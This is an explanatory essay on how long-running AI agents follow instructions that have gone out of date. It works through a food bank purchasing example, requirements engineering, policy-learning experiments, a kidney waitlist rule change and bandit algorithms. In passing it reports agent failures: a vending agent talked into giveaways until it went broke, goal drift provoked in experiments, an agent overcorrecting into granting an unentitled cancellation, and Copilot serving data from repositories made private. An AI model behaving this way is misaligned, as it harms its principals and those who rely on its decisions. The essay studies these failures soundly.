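# How long-running AI agents should keep up with the changing needs of the people they serve

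## What it means for an agent's instructions to go out of date

An AI agent is software that uses a large language model to carry out tasks for someone. It plans steps and uses tools such as email, a web browser or a purchasing account. Most early agents worked briefly on a request, finished it and kept nothing from it. In 2026, many agents work on a single job for weeks or months, and the people they work for may come to want something different in that time. An agent may then follow its instructions exactly and still serve those people badly.

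How a long-running agent should keep up with people's changing needs is a problem in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. But Long and Chilton (2026) point out in *SPEAR* that much alignment work settles everything before the system goes into use: developers collect human feedback, fit the model to it and release the result. People's intentions are rarely complete or stable at that point.

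The *principal* is the person, organisation or community on whose behalf an agent acts. The principal's *need* is what the principal wants now, whether or not anyone has written it down. An agent cannot look this need up, so it works from a *specification*, the recorded form of the need, which may be a prompt, a policy document, a stored preference or a reward function (a formula that scores the agent's behaviour). A *stale specification* matched the need when someone wrote it but no longer does. Many other specifications never matched the need, because their writers forgot something or asked for whatever was easy to measure. Better drafting would have helped with those, but it does little against staleness, because the text was right when it was written.

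### Agents that stay in the job

An agent can be deployed for months without running continuously. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey covering 435 works, defines such agents by persistence, meaning that what the agent does now depends on records from earlier sessions. *Building always-on agents* (Anthropic, 2026), a guide for developers, describes an agent that is idle most of the time. An event, such as a scheduled task or a message from another program, starts it up. The agent then does some work, saves information about what happened and goes idle again. Besides the model, the system has an inbox for events, timers, a memory, a set of permissions and an outbox for results. An instruction that somebody typed in January can therefore govern a purchase the agent makes in June with nobody else in the conversation.

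Consumer products took this form in the autumn of 2026. Shivam's *Chatbots to always-on AI* describes OpenAI's Dots, which launched on September 29, as well as Meta's Muse and Google's Gemini Spark. All three keep working after the user leaves, and Dots and Muse also retain context from earlier work. A Dot's owner can set rules for which actions it may take alone, which need approval and which it may never take (Digital Trends, *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act*, 2026), and such rules have no natural end date.

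*Memory as Infrastructure* (Helwig, 2026) describes eight months of work with a single coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, on a research codebase of 633,446 lines. The agent works from a "constitution" of standing rules and 389 curated memory files. In the last two months alone, the work crossed 90 session boundaries, and each time the agent had to resume from these records. Under Helwig's rules, running code outranks memory, so the agent must check a claim in a months-old document against the code before building on it. This is one project, and Helwig also built the memory system, so it proves little about agents in general, but it does show a good way to check whether an old note about code still holds. An agent can't check an old note about what its principal wants in the same way, because there is no file to search for what the principal wants now.

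The other deployment is a shop run by an agent called Luna. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, recounts how Andon Labs, a safety startup, signed a three-year lease in San Francisco, gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to open a store and make a profit. The company had started with a vending machine in Anthropic's office and moved on to AI-run stores and cafes within a year, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine*. Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026) describes the shop as a stress test of what an agent can and cannot handle. Luna's instruction was to make a profit, while its principal mostly wanted to learn where agents fail. This mismatch existed on opening day, so it does not count as staleness.

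### Changed needs, changed circumstances and wandering agents

When people start complaining about an agent that serves them, their needs may have changed, the world may have changed while their needs stayed the same, or the agent's behavior may have drifted. The complaints sound much alike in all three cases, but each case needs a different fix.

Long and Chilton give an example of a changed need. A traveller in upper Manhattan tells a booking agent that JFK, the less convenient airport, is fine if it saves at least $100. The agent stores this trade-off and applies it to later trips, but by then the traveller cares more about a short ride to the airport. Because the traveller's preference has changed and the fares and distances have not, only a new specification will fix the problem.

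A user's circumstances can change while their needs stay the same. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's account of how ChatGPT's memory works, gives an example. A user mentions being in Singapore and wanting dinner. Later, back home in California, the same user asks for takeaway that is still open and gets a list of places in Singapore. The user still wants something nearby to eat that night, but the agent's record of their location is out of date. Fixing this kind of error doesn't require asking the user about their aims. OpenAI's newer memory system does it automatically, by rewriting a planned trip as a past one once the dates have gone by. Several benchmarks now test agents on updates of this kind.

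Luna is an example of an agent that strayed. It had written an attendance policy for the shop, then lost track of it for months while a worker turned up late for 17 of 23 shifts. Nothing in Stan's account suggests that Andon Labs had changed its mind about punctuality. The company eventually told Luna to search its memory for its own rules and assess the worker again. Luna then recommended parting ways, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Researchers use the term *goal drift* when an agent departs from its assigned goal although the need hasn't changed, and they have also provoked it in experiments. Luna's lapse was related but milder, because it lost track of a rule rather than the goal.

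Sending the agent back to its instructions worked for Luna. It would make things worse for the traveller, because the saved preference is out of date and the booking agent would reread it and choose JFK again. The opposite mistake is to treat every complaint as a sign that someone's needs have changed, and an agent that does this can lose sight of its job's purpose altogether. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorted 695 publicly reported failures of AI agents. In one, a Claude agent ran an office vending business for three weeks and let customers talk it into price cuts and giveaways until the business went broke.

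We can't tell from the incident records how common each kind of trouble is. Wang and colleagues count 56 incidents of "accumulated behavioral drift", but their definition covers both agents that leave their intended role and agents that no longer do what the user currently wants. They also caution that their counts reflect what people reported, not how often things go wrong. The repositories collect cases that caused harm or drew public controversy, so they are unlikely to include an agent that keeps buying the wrong groceries.

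These categories also overlap in practice. A factory closure changes a town's circumstances, and after a few months the town's charities may well want different things. Machine-learning researchers make a related distinction between *real drift*, which changes the right response to a given situation, and *virtual drift*, which changes only which situations arise.

### A food bank's purchasing agent

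An invented example shows how to measure what is lost when an agent follows an out-of-date specification. A food bank has an agent that places one order a day, either with supplier A, which sells cheap tinned food, or with supplier B, which sells fresh food. In January the board wants above all to get as much food onto the shelves as the budget allows. Given the board's priorities, a day's order is worth 0.70 on average from A and 0.50 from B. The board writes these priorities into a purchasing policy, and the agent correctly buys from A.

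In June the board comes to put nutrition ahead of volume, and the two values swap. A day with A is now worth 0.50 and a day with B 0.70. Prices and stock are the same as before, and nobody edits the policy. The food bank is the principal here, the board's current priorities are the need, and the purchasing policy is the specification. (Whether a board can speak for the families who eat the food is a fair question, and the example leaves it aside.)

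From the day of the swap, an agent that stays with A loses 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 units of value a day. Over 90 days, the food bank gets 45 units instead of 63, a loss of 18. Each day's loss looks small, but the total is about what the food bank would lose if the agent placed no order on 26 of those days and chose correctly on the rest.

That is an *abrupt* change, such as one that follows a board meeting, a merger or a new director. A *gradual* change has no such date. Suppose A falls from 0.70 to 0.50 in a straight line over the 90 days while B rises from 0.50 to 0.70. A remains the better choice until day 45, and an agent that stays with it loses only about 4.5 units by day 90, then the full 0.20 a day after that. A *recurring* change brings back an old need. If the board cares most about fresh food every summer and about volume every winter, an agent that never adjusts loses 18 units in each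 90-day summer. An agent that adjusts in June and discards its January records does better at first, but has to relearn the value of tins in the autumn.

### Why nobody notices

If the food bank had a dashboard built in January that scored each order by January's priorities, it would show a score of 0.70 a day all summer.

This is how people ordinarily check delegated work. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, a survey of agents that do office, software and research work, write the check as a function:

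S = V(T, E₀, τ, E, O)

S is the assessment, and V is the procedure that produces it. T is the task as somebody stated it, E₀ and E are the state of the workspace at the start and now, τ is the record of the agent's actions, and O is the outcome. The principal's present need can affect the assessment only through T, because it is not an input of its own. The food bank's task was stated in January.

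Over 90 days the scores on the dashboard add up to 63 units, which is what the food bank would have received if the agent had switched to B on the right day. The total therefore gives no sign that the agent failed to switch. If the agent had switched, its displayed score would have fallen to 0.50, and a manager who trusted the dashboard would have ordered it back to A.

Commercial systems can partly address this problem. In its announcement of Presence, a service that sets up agents inside companies, OpenAI (2026) describes automatic graders that check whether an agent reached the right outcome and followed company policy. Policies can change after launch. Live sessions, quality signals and the cases an agent hands over to staff show where it falls short, and the company's teams test and approve each update. Much of this depends on dissatisfied people speaking up.

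Often they work around the agent instead. Volunteers at the food bank buy lettuce out of petty cash, and a family that wanted vegetables tries the church down the road. Each fix is sensible for the person who makes it, but it removes a complaint that might have reached the board. Something similar happens to the traveller in Long and Chilton's hypothetical case. The company's payment account is unavailable, so the traveller lets the agent use a personal card for one booking and claims the money back. The agent proposes the card again, and the traveller accepts because it is convenient. Before long the traveller is routinely advancing money to an employer, while the agent's record shows a series of successful bookings. The claim that workarounds hide outdated instructions in this way rests more on plausibility than on measurement.

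Supervisors also watch a system less closely when it has given no trouble. Wang and colleagues list a long run without incident among the things people mistake for a safeguard. Their starkest case is a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot for months. On the driver's last trip, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes, and the driver's hands were on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time.

Meanwhile, the agent's own orders accumulate and start to look like evidence of what the food bank wants. By the end of August, the food bank's files hold about eight months of orders from A, with the invoices paid and no objections recorded. An agent that reads those files to learn what the food bank likes will find strong evidence that it likes tins, and so will any newer model that inherits them. But the orders are there because the agent placed them. Long and Chilton make the general point that a user who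 keeps accepting a saved default strengthens it, even if nobody has checked that it is still appropriate. Ding and colleagues add that an agent's memory system may retrieve a months-old summary more readily than fresh evidence, with nothing to mark the summary as expired.

Even when a principal has recorded a change, the agent may be using a copy that doesn't include it. Wang and colleagues cite Microsoft Copilot, which kept returning stored content from more than 20,000 repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub after their owners had made them private. Copilot was still working from a snapshot taken before the change.

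The correction has to come from outside the score. Xu and colleagues propose that the written task for an open-ended job include an agreed interval and criteria for closing or renewing it. If the purchasing policy had lapsed on June 30, the board would at least have had to look at it. An expiry date still doesn't settle what the agent should do between renewals, and there are five main answers to that question.

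The agent can follow the written mandate and buy from A until the board formally amends the policy. It can give more weight to what it has learned about each supplier's worth since June than to what it learned in January. It can monitor for change, staying with A and reconsidering only if a statistical test detects a change. It can infer what the board probably wants today from the board's past statements and behaviour and from outside events, then act on that inference (*extrapolation*). Or it can ask the board again to choose between tins and fresh food (*re-elicitation*).

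## The case for keeping to the written mandate until it is formally changed

On this view, the food bank's agent should keep buying tins all summer. The board can vote for fresh food if it wants it, and until it does, the agent should not guess. The food bank loses 0.20 units a day as a result. People who hold this view accept the loss for two reasons.

One reason is that nobody can properly audit an agent that revises its own goals. Suppose the agent rewrites the purchasing policy in June, and in September a donor asks why the food bank stopped buying tins. An auditor would compare the orders with the policy, but because the agent produced both, they would match even if it had misread the board or been misled by a supplier's sales emails. The other reason is that choosing between volume and nutrition means choosing what the charity is for. The board has a right to make that choice, and a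 duty to make it because it answers to donors and to the families who eat the food.

The most developed version of this position, and several attempts to loosen it, come from requirements engineering, the discipline of establishing what a system must do.

### What a specification depends on

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the field a central formula in *Four dark corners of requirements engineering* (1997). Zave says the work began with ideas Jackson had developed over many years.

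K, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement, which Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, defines as a condition on the environment, the relevant part of the world outside the machine. S is the specification, which gives a programmer enough information to build the machine without knowing anything more about the environment. K is the set of domain assumptions, which engineers take to be true of the environment. The symbol ⊢ means "entails", so if the assumptions hold and the machine meets its specification, the requirement must be satisfied.

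In January, the food bank's R is that the shelves get as much food as the budget allows. K includes the belief that supplier A's tins give more food for the money than supplier B's vegetables. S is the rule that each day's order goes to A.

This arrangement can fail in two ways. If A doubles its prices, K becomes false. The agent still follows S and the board still wants volume, but the shelves no longer get as much food as they could. Somebody has to write a new S, but they don't need to ask the board about its aims. The second failure comes in June, when the board puts nutrition first and R changes. Every assumption about the suppliers is still true, and K and S still entail the old requirement. An engineer who rechecked the reasoning line by line would find no mistake, because it still correctly shows how to meet the requirement the board has dropped.

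Chopra (2012), in *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation*, takes the strictest view of who may correct a system's goals. Engineers build a system to meet a chosen set of requirements, and Chopra argues that the system cannot reason about that set, because a solution cannot reason about the problem it solves. Even if the client would have accepted either of two goals at the outset, a system built for one may not switch to the other when the first fails in operation. Chopra's more practical objection is that an engineer who reads "goods will be ordered quickly" as "within two days" has made a business decision that belonged to the client.

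An agent built on a language model can read the board's minutes, notice that they clash with the purchasing policy and draft a better policy. The claim that a system cannot reason about its requirements is therefore less convincing than it once was. The practical objection is still convincing, because if an engineer shouldn't settle the client's business questions by interpretation, it is hard to see why an agent should.

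### Requirements written for a changing world

Researchers have tried for three decades to write requirements that cope with change. In 1995, Stephen Fickas and Martin Feather proposed *requirements monitoring*, in which engineers keep checking after release that the running system still meets its requirements. *Review on Requirements Modeling and Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes this as a way to diagnose violations caused by a changed environment or an invalid assumption. One of Fickas and Feather's example requirements was that people should not wait "unduly long" for a licence. Chopra points out that nobody can tell when a system has broken such a rule, and rewrites it with a limit of five days.

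The food bank's version might be: *Averaged over each calendar month, orders shall be worth at least 0.65 a day by the January priorities.* If A's prices rise and the average falls to 0.55, the monitor raises an alarm. In June it raises no alarm, because the score by January's priorities is still 0.70. This kind of monitor can detect a failure in K but not a change in R.

RELAX, a language by Jon Whittle and colleagues, loosens the requirement itself. Chopra describes their example of a smart home that must raise an alarm if a resident called Mary stops moving about, and whose fridge must keep track of all food packages. In RELAX, the fridge tracks "AS MANY" packages "AS POSSIBLE", so the home can neglect the fridge when it needs its resources to watch over Mary. For the food bank one could write: *The agent shall stay within budget and shall order AS MANY crates of fresh food AS POSSIBLE.*

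That wording would let the agent move towards B in June without an amendment, but it would also have let the agent do so in January, when the board wanted tins. The board could also never show that the agent had bought too few crates, which is a serious defect for anyone who cares about audit. RELAX uses fuzzy logic to define satisfaction as a matter of degree, and Chopra asks whether a client who is happy at degree 100 would also be happy at 99, 60 or 30.

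An *awareness requirement* is a requirement about how often another requirement succeeds or fails. *Requirements-driven Dynamic Adaptation to Mitigate Runtime Uncertainties for Self-adaptive Systems* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) describes a family of approaches that treat monitoring in this way. For example, an awareness requirement might say that the monthly 0.65 requirement shall fail no more than once a year. This distinguishes an occasional bad month from a persistent problem, but it can't account for failures the monitor doesn't detect.

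An *evolution requirement* specifies in advance how and when another requirement will change: *On June 1, replace "rank suppliers by volume" with "rank suppliers by nutrition"; on September 1, change it back.* The board has approved both rankings and the dates of the switch, so the agent is following one longer instruction rather than revising its own goal. Chopra makes the same point formally. A list of the form "in situation 1, meet these requirements; in situation 2, meet those" is itself the client's complete requirement, and a system that follows it reasons no more about its requirements than a system whose list has one entry.

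Evolution requirements work very well for recurring changes. If the board wants fresh food every summer, the rule above avoids all 18 units of the 90-day loss, and the agent has nothing to learn or relearn. But evolution requirements don't help with a change that nobody foresaw, like the one in the original example.

*SACRE* (Zavala, Franch and colleagues, 2018) splits a requirement into a behaviour and the context in which it applies, such as turning on the windscreen wipers when it rains. Its system uses machine learning on sensor data to revise what counts as the context, and leaves the behaviour as people wrote it. They tested it on a simulated smart vehicle. A food bank agent built this way might learn that "summer" should start in May, but it wouldn't learn that the board no longer wanted tins.

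### How a mandate changes on purpose

If the agent may not change the mandate, people need a reliable way to change it. Engineers call this *change control*, and at the food bank it might work like this.

A volunteer files a *request*, reporting that staff keep buying lettuce out of petty cash and asking the board to reconsider the policy. The manager then does an *impact analysis* to work out how switching to B would affect the budget, the storage space and any contract with A. The board gives or refuses its *approval*, and this step also lets somebody stop a forged or mistaken amendment. If the board approves, the manager issues a new *version* of the policy with a number and a starting date, keeps the old one, and checks that the agent has loaded the new text. The new version lapses after its *expiry date* unless the board renews it.

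An agent that keeps strictly to its mandate can still file the request, tell the manager that the policy and the minutes disagree, and attach a draft amendment. It keeps buying tins until it gets an answer. This makes the objection that the view makes agents obtuse much weaker.

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, adapt change control to agents. They want each agent's written terms to include an "evolution policy" with rules for versions, tests that old behaviour still works, and a way to roll back a bad update. An agent can change even when its instructions don't, such as when the developer swaps the underlying model. In their example of an agent that coordinates hospital discharges, a model upgrade requires new tests of the limits on the agent's authority and of its rules for calling in a human, followed by sign-off from clinicians. They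 worked this out with two senior practitioners and have not yet tried it on a working system.

Long-running agents complicate the version step, because an update can arrive while an agent is halfway through a job. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng et al., 2026) reports that the team behind Anthropic's Research feature handled this by running the old and new versions side by side and gradually moving traffic to the new one. The survey covers 355 papers on the engineering of agents, but requirements work makes up the smallest share of the contributions it counts, and evidence from sustained operation is limited. The engineering case for written mandates therefore rests mainly on experience with older kinds of software.

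Current practice is much looser than change control. Cannavale, Della Porta and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Requirements for Generative AI Agents*, interviewed 36 practitioners in Europe, Canada and the United States. Many teams used the system prompt, the standing text that tells the model how to behave, as their requirements document and had no separate specification. Practitioners disagreed about edits to the prompt, which one called "a requirements decision" and another a technical tweak. A third practitioner often had to change old prompts because the requirement had changed, and described this as "a kind of drift".

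This is awkward for the view, because keeping to the mandate until it is formally changed means little if a developer can change it while fixing a bug. Cannavale and colleagues advise teams to keep versions of their prompts, review them with the people they affect, and trace each decision about requirements to the prompt's text. Their evidence comes only from interviews and mostly concerns how teams build agents, rather than how prompts fare over months of service. One practitioner they interviewed had a small, well-defined project whose requirements were nearly right at the start, so constant revision isn't inevitable.

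### Tests of agents with faulty policies

*PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested what an agent does when its written policy is wrong. It used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves the customers of an airline or a shop under a written policy. Audits had found tasks whose official answers contradict the policy document. *PolicyBank* kept these contradictions, treating the document as a flawed policy and the official answers as what the company really wanted.

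The paper identifies three kinds of gap in the written policies. In the first, the agent treats a list of examples as complete. The airline's policy offers insured customers a refund if they cancel for "health or weather reasons", but the company also meant to cover other unforeseen circumstances. In the second, the policy lacks an exception. The shop lets customers exchange an item only for a different version of the same product, so a customer whose chair arrived broken can't exchange it for the same chair. In the third, the policy ties together two things that should be separate. The airline compensates customers for a delay only if they also want to change or cancel the flight.

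For affected tasks, the team wrote "sister tasks" with the same gap: a simpler version, one with a different customer and one with added distractions. There were 21 for the airline and 9 for the shop. The agent did the original task first, got feedback on it, and went straight on to the sister tasks. The table gives the airline results for Gemini 3 Pro. The last column is stricter and counts a task only if the agent gets it right in all four attempts.

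| What the agent had to help it | Sister tasks passed in one try | Passed in all four tries |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy only | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Synapse (memory of successful runs) | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Agent Workflow Memory (routines drawn from successful runs) | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| ReasoningBank (lessons from successes and failures) | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| PolicyBank, told only pass or fail | 0.31 | 0.00 |
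| PolicyBank, also told what should have happened | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Policy clarification written by a person | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The same model with only the written policy passed 66% of the airline's original tasks, so it was not generally incompetent. It followed the policy as written. Claude Opus 4.5 was less literal and passed 30% of the sister tasks without memory and 72% with PolicyBank.

The ordinary memory systems did so badly because their designers took the policy as given and tried to make agents better at following it. Synapse and Agent Workflow Memory learn from successful runs and discard the failures, which are the only evidence that a clause is wrong. ReasoningBank keeps lessons from failures but files them by task, so the agent doesn't learn which clause to distrust. These memory systems therefore reinforce what Choi and colleagues call "compliant but wrong" behaviour. PolicyBank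 instead keeps an entry for each kind of action, such as cancelling an insured booking, with the conditions under which the agent may take it. After each task, a second model uses the feedback to revise the entries.

These policies were badly drafted from the start rather than stale, but the symptom is the same. The experiment is evidence against agents that treat a policy as beyond question, but not against formal amendment. PolicyBank's agent changed its reading of the policy only after a trusted developer had corrected it, and a person's written clarification still worked better and far more consistently. The agent could also overcorrect. After a correction about insurance refunds, it widened the rule too far and, on another task, allowed a cancellation the customer wasn't entitled to. It narrowed the rule after feedback on that task.

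*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to automating change control. Its system allows or refuses each of an agent's actions under a set of formal rules. When feedback exposes a mistake, a language model proposes an edit to the rules. A program that uses no language model then rejects any edit that is malformed or that would make two rules give opposite results for the same case. A rule that passes takes effect only once enough evidence supports it. With the default settings, it needs 13 supporting cases if no case contradicts it, about 32 if one does, and about 51 if two do.

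The caution helped on a mixed stream of cases from three safety and security benchmarks. After its updates, VEPA got 3.8% of previously correct decisions wrong, while four other learning methods got between 6.6% and 12.7% wrong. VEPA also had the best overall accuracy score. In a separate comparison, removing the check for malformed and conflicting rules hurt performance by far the most, and letting new rules take effect immediately hurt it much less.

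But VEPA has no board, and evidence takes the place of a person's approval. That suits a rule against leaking passwords better than a choice between tins and vegetables. Counting changed decisions as errors also assumes that the right answers haven't changed. The mixed stream varies which risks turn up but keeps the correct answer to each case fixed, so it tests only virtual drift, not real drift.

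In the food bank example, the agent has placed about 150 orders with A by June, all of them correct at the time. If VEPA then considered a rule against ordering from A, it would count those orders as contradictions, and each contradiction increases the number of supporting cases required by about 19. Unless its conditions could include the date, the new rule would need roughly 2,860 supporting cases, or nearly eight years of daily orders, whereas the board could make the same change by vote in one evening.

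### The kidney waiting list

Formal amendment can also be slow, and people can suffer while they wait for it. In the United States, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for kidney waiting lists. Waiting time is one of the most important factors in getting a kidney. An adult on the list begins to build it up when dialysis starts or when kidney function falls to 20 or below on a standard measure, whichever comes first. Doctors usually estimate kidney function from a blood test, and the result is called the eGFR.

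For years, common formulas for eGFR included the patient's race. They gave Black patients a result about 16–18% higher, according to ConsultantLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time to Waitlisted Black Kidney Candidates*. A Black patient whose result would otherwise have been 18 got a result of about 21 and did not yet qualify.

In Zave and Jackson's terms, the requirement had not changed, since patients were still supposed to start building up waiting time once their kidney function fell to a certain level. The error was in the domain knowledge (K), which included the assumption that the same blood test result meant healthier kidneys in a Black patient. Although the need did not change, the case shows how long a careful institution can take to amend a rule after experts have rejected the reasoning behind it.

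In 2021, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a formula without race. OPTN's board voted to ban race-based formulas in June 2022, and the ban took effect on July 27. That fixed future calculations but gave people already on the list no way to recover lost waiting time, as OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* acknowledges. The board approved a remedy on December 5, 2022, and it took effect on January 5, 2023, more than five months after the ban did.

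OPTN's *Waiting time modifications for candidates affected by race-inclusive eGFR calculations* required hospitals to review their lists, find the Black candidates whose waiting time had started late because of the old formula, and backdate it. Hospitals also had to notify every candidate on the list before and after the review, according to UNOS's *Implementation notice* (2023). Each program had to attest by January 3, 2024 that it had finished.

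*6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2023) reports results from the first six months. By July 5, 2023, the network had completed 6,103 waiting-time corrections, with a median of 1.7 years and a maximum of 16.4 years. Of the candidates with corrected times, 506 had already received a kidney. Only 12 of the 232 active kidney programs had attested that their review was complete.

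The American Kidney Fund puts the eventual total at over 21,000 people, who gained just over a year and a half of waiting time each on average, or more than 30,000 years combined. It also cites a study that linked the change to about five more transplants for every 1,000 listings of Black patients. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) also links the change to higher transplant rates.

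A defender of written mandates could argue that the formal route helped by giving everyone the same rule. Patients at different hospitals compete for the same organs, so if each hospital, or each hospital's agent, had corrected waiting times in its own way, a patient's place in the queue would have depended on where they had registered. The correction also relied on old test results, which hospitals had kept and could use to work out when a patient should have qualified. Howell notes that missing dates or lab values left some applications incomplete.

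The case counts more strongly against the claim that changing the goal is the principal's right and duty. The board and the hospitals had the power to amend the rule, but the delay harmed the patients. A corrected date also cannot help someone who died waiting. The food bank has the same problem on a smaller scale, because providing vegetables in September does not make up for failing to provide them when families wanted them in June.

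### Expiry dates and scheduled reviews

The usual reply is that slow amendment is a fault in how organisations manage their mandates, which they can fix without letting agents choose their own goals. If every policy has an expiry date, the board will review it even if nobody complains. Suppose the food bank's board changes its mind on June 1 and the policy lapses on June 30. If the board then switches to B, the food bank has lost 30 × 0.20 = 6 units instead of the 18 it would lose over 90 days. A shorter interval would reduce the loss further but take more of the board's time, and the best length depends on how often needs change.

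OPTN built scheduled reviews into its amendments. It planned reports on the ban on race-based formulas at about six months, one year and two years, and on the remedy at about six months and one year. The six-month report on the remedy showed that few programs had attested by July 2023. But Howell did not complete it until mid-November, about seven weeks before the deadline, so scheduled reviews can also run late.

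An expiry date also needs a rule for what happens if the board doesn't meet in time. If the agent stops ordering, the food bank gets nothing, which is much worse than the 0.50 a day it gets from the wrong supplier. It would be better for the agent to lose some of its authority. Arora and colleagues distinguish actions an agent may take alone from actions it may only propose until a person approves them. On July 1, the daily order could move from the first group to the second. The food would keep arriving, but a staff member would have to look at each order and would have a reason to chase the board.

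The expiry date helps only if someone uses the review to ask the members whether they would still choose tins. A board that just glances at the dashboard on June 30 will see a steady 0.70 and renew the policy for another six months.

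## The case for giving recent evidence more weight

An agent can give each piece of evidence about what its principal wants slightly less weight every day. Evidence from January then counts for less by the end of the summer, so the agent can adapt without waiting for the board to review its policy or for anyone to notice or announce a change.

To work this way, the food bank would replace the rule "buy from A" with something like "buy from the supplier with the better recent ratings". Staff or families would rate the food, and the agent would keep a running average that gives recent days more weight. How quickly the agent should forget old ratings is a version of the bandit problem, which researchers have studied mathematically.

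### The bandit problem

The bandit problem takes its name from "one-armed bandit", an old nickname for a slot machine. *A Survey of Online Experiment Design with the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit* (Burtini, Loeppky and Lawrence, 2015) describes a player who faces several machines with different, unknown payoffs and plays one at a time. The player sees only what the chosen machine pays. A player who always picks the machine that looks best may miss a better one, but trying the others costs money.

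The food bank's agent chooses between K = 2 machines, the two suppliers, once a day for T rounds. Its *regret* is the value it loses compared with someone who knew the best choice all along. If the average payoffs never change, good methods keep regret to roughly the logarithm of T. The logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9 and that of 2,000 is 7.6, so the second thousand rounds add very little regret.

In a *non-stationary bandit*, the average payoffs change over time, and the choice of benchmark matters more. Suppose the food bank's agent buys from A all year, although B has been better since June 1. The agent earns 12.6 units less than if it had bought from B all year, which was the best single choice. It earns 42.8 units less than if it had switched to B on June 1. This second figure is the *dynamic regret*, the loss compared with choosing the best option at each moment.

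*Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) also measures how much the world changes. It takes the largest change in any option's average payoff each day and adds these changes up over the whole period. The *variation budget*, V, is a cap on that total. The food bank's change in June uses 0.20 of the budget, since both suppliers' values move by 0.20 on the same day. A gradual swap over 90 days also uses 0.20. If a board wants fresh food every summer and tins every winter, the changes use 0.40 a year.

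### Two ways to forget

Many bandit methods use an *upper confidence bound*, or UCB. The agent scores each option by adding a bonus for uncertainty to the option's average payoff so far, then picks the option with the highest score. The bonus is large for options that have rarely been tried, so the agent tries them again.

Garivier and Moulines (2008), in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems*, analysed two versions of UCB that give older evidence less weight. Kocsis and Szepesvári proposed the first, *discounted UCB*, which uses a discount γ between 0 and 1. At the food bank, it would work as follows.

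1. Order once from each supplier.
2. Each day, multiply the weight of every past rating by γ. With γ = 0.98, a rating that is 10 days old has a weight of 0.98¹⁰, or 0.82.
3. For each supplier i, add up the weights of the days on which the agent chose it. Call this total N(i). Use the same weights to work out the supplier's average rating.
4. Work out the bonus, 2B√(ξ log n / N(i)). Here B is the highest possible rating, ξ is a constant of about ½, and n is the sum of N(i) over all suppliers.
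5. Order from the supplier with the highest average plus bonus, then go back to step 2.

If γ is 1, nothing fades and this is essentially ordinary UCB. With γ = 0.98, if the agent stops buying from B, the total N(B) shrinks by 2% a day. After 90 days it has fallen to 16% of its old value, which makes B's bonus about two and a half times as large. The growing bonus eventually leads the agent to try B again.

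Garivier and Moulines introduced the second version, *sliding-window UCB*. It counts each of the last τ days in full and ignores everything older. The bonus becomes B√(ξ log τ / N(i)) once the window is full, and the other steps stay the same.

Both versions need tuning, and the recommended settings depend on how many changes to expect. For a year of daily orders with one change, Garivier and Moulines's formulas give a discount of about 0.987 or a window of about 93 days.

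They tested both forgetting methods against ordinary UCB in a simulation with 10,000 rounds and three options. The third option started out mediocre, became the best at round 3,000 and became mediocre again at round 5,000. Ordinary UCB coped well with the first change because it had rarely tried the third option and was still uncertain about it. After the second change, it took a very long time to return to the right option. The forgetting methods took much less time.

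### Why a good record in a fixed world is a bad sign

Garivier and Moulines also proved that this weakness is unavoidable for any method whose regret is only logarithmic in a fixed world. In some changing world, such a method must have regret of at least a constant times T / log T.

To keep its regret that low, a method must almost stop trying the options that look bad. Over 10,000 rounds, it might try a poor option only a few dozen times. If we divide those rounds into long blocks, there will be at least one block in which the method hardly tries the poor option. If that option becomes the best for the length of that block, the method probably won't detect the change.

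When T is 10,000, leaving out constants, log T is about 9 and T / log T is about 1,090. A method can balance the two cases, but Garivier and Moulines show that every method must lose on the order of √T, here 100, in at least one of them. An agent that looks almost perfectly efficient while the board's priorities are steady has probably stopped checking whether they have changed.

### How much loss is unavoidable

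Besbes and colleagues worked out the best that any method can guarantee for a given variation budget. Up to a constant and a small logarithmic factor, the worst-case dynamic regret is

K^(1/3) V^(1/3) T^(2/3)

The proof uses an opponent who divides the period into blocks and secretly picks a new best option at the start of each one. The opponent makes this option only slightly better than the others, so the agent needs about a whole block to identify it. By then the next block is starting, and what the agent has learned is useless. Smaller differences are harder to spot and use up less of the budget per switch, but the agent also loses less each day by choosing the wrong option. The formula comes from the size of difference that best balances these effects for the opponent.

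If the total amount of change stays the same, the agent's average daily loss shrinks slowly as the job gets longer. The job must last eight times as long to halve the daily loss. Eight times as much change over the same period doubles the total loss. If the principal's needs keep changing at a steady pace indefinitely, the total amount of change grows in proportion to the length of the job, and no method can guarantee that the average daily loss will shrink towards zero.

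This guarantee covers the worst case, in which changes are timed to mislead the agent. A food bank's board does not time its decisions that way, so its purchasing agent can reasonably hope to do better than the formula.

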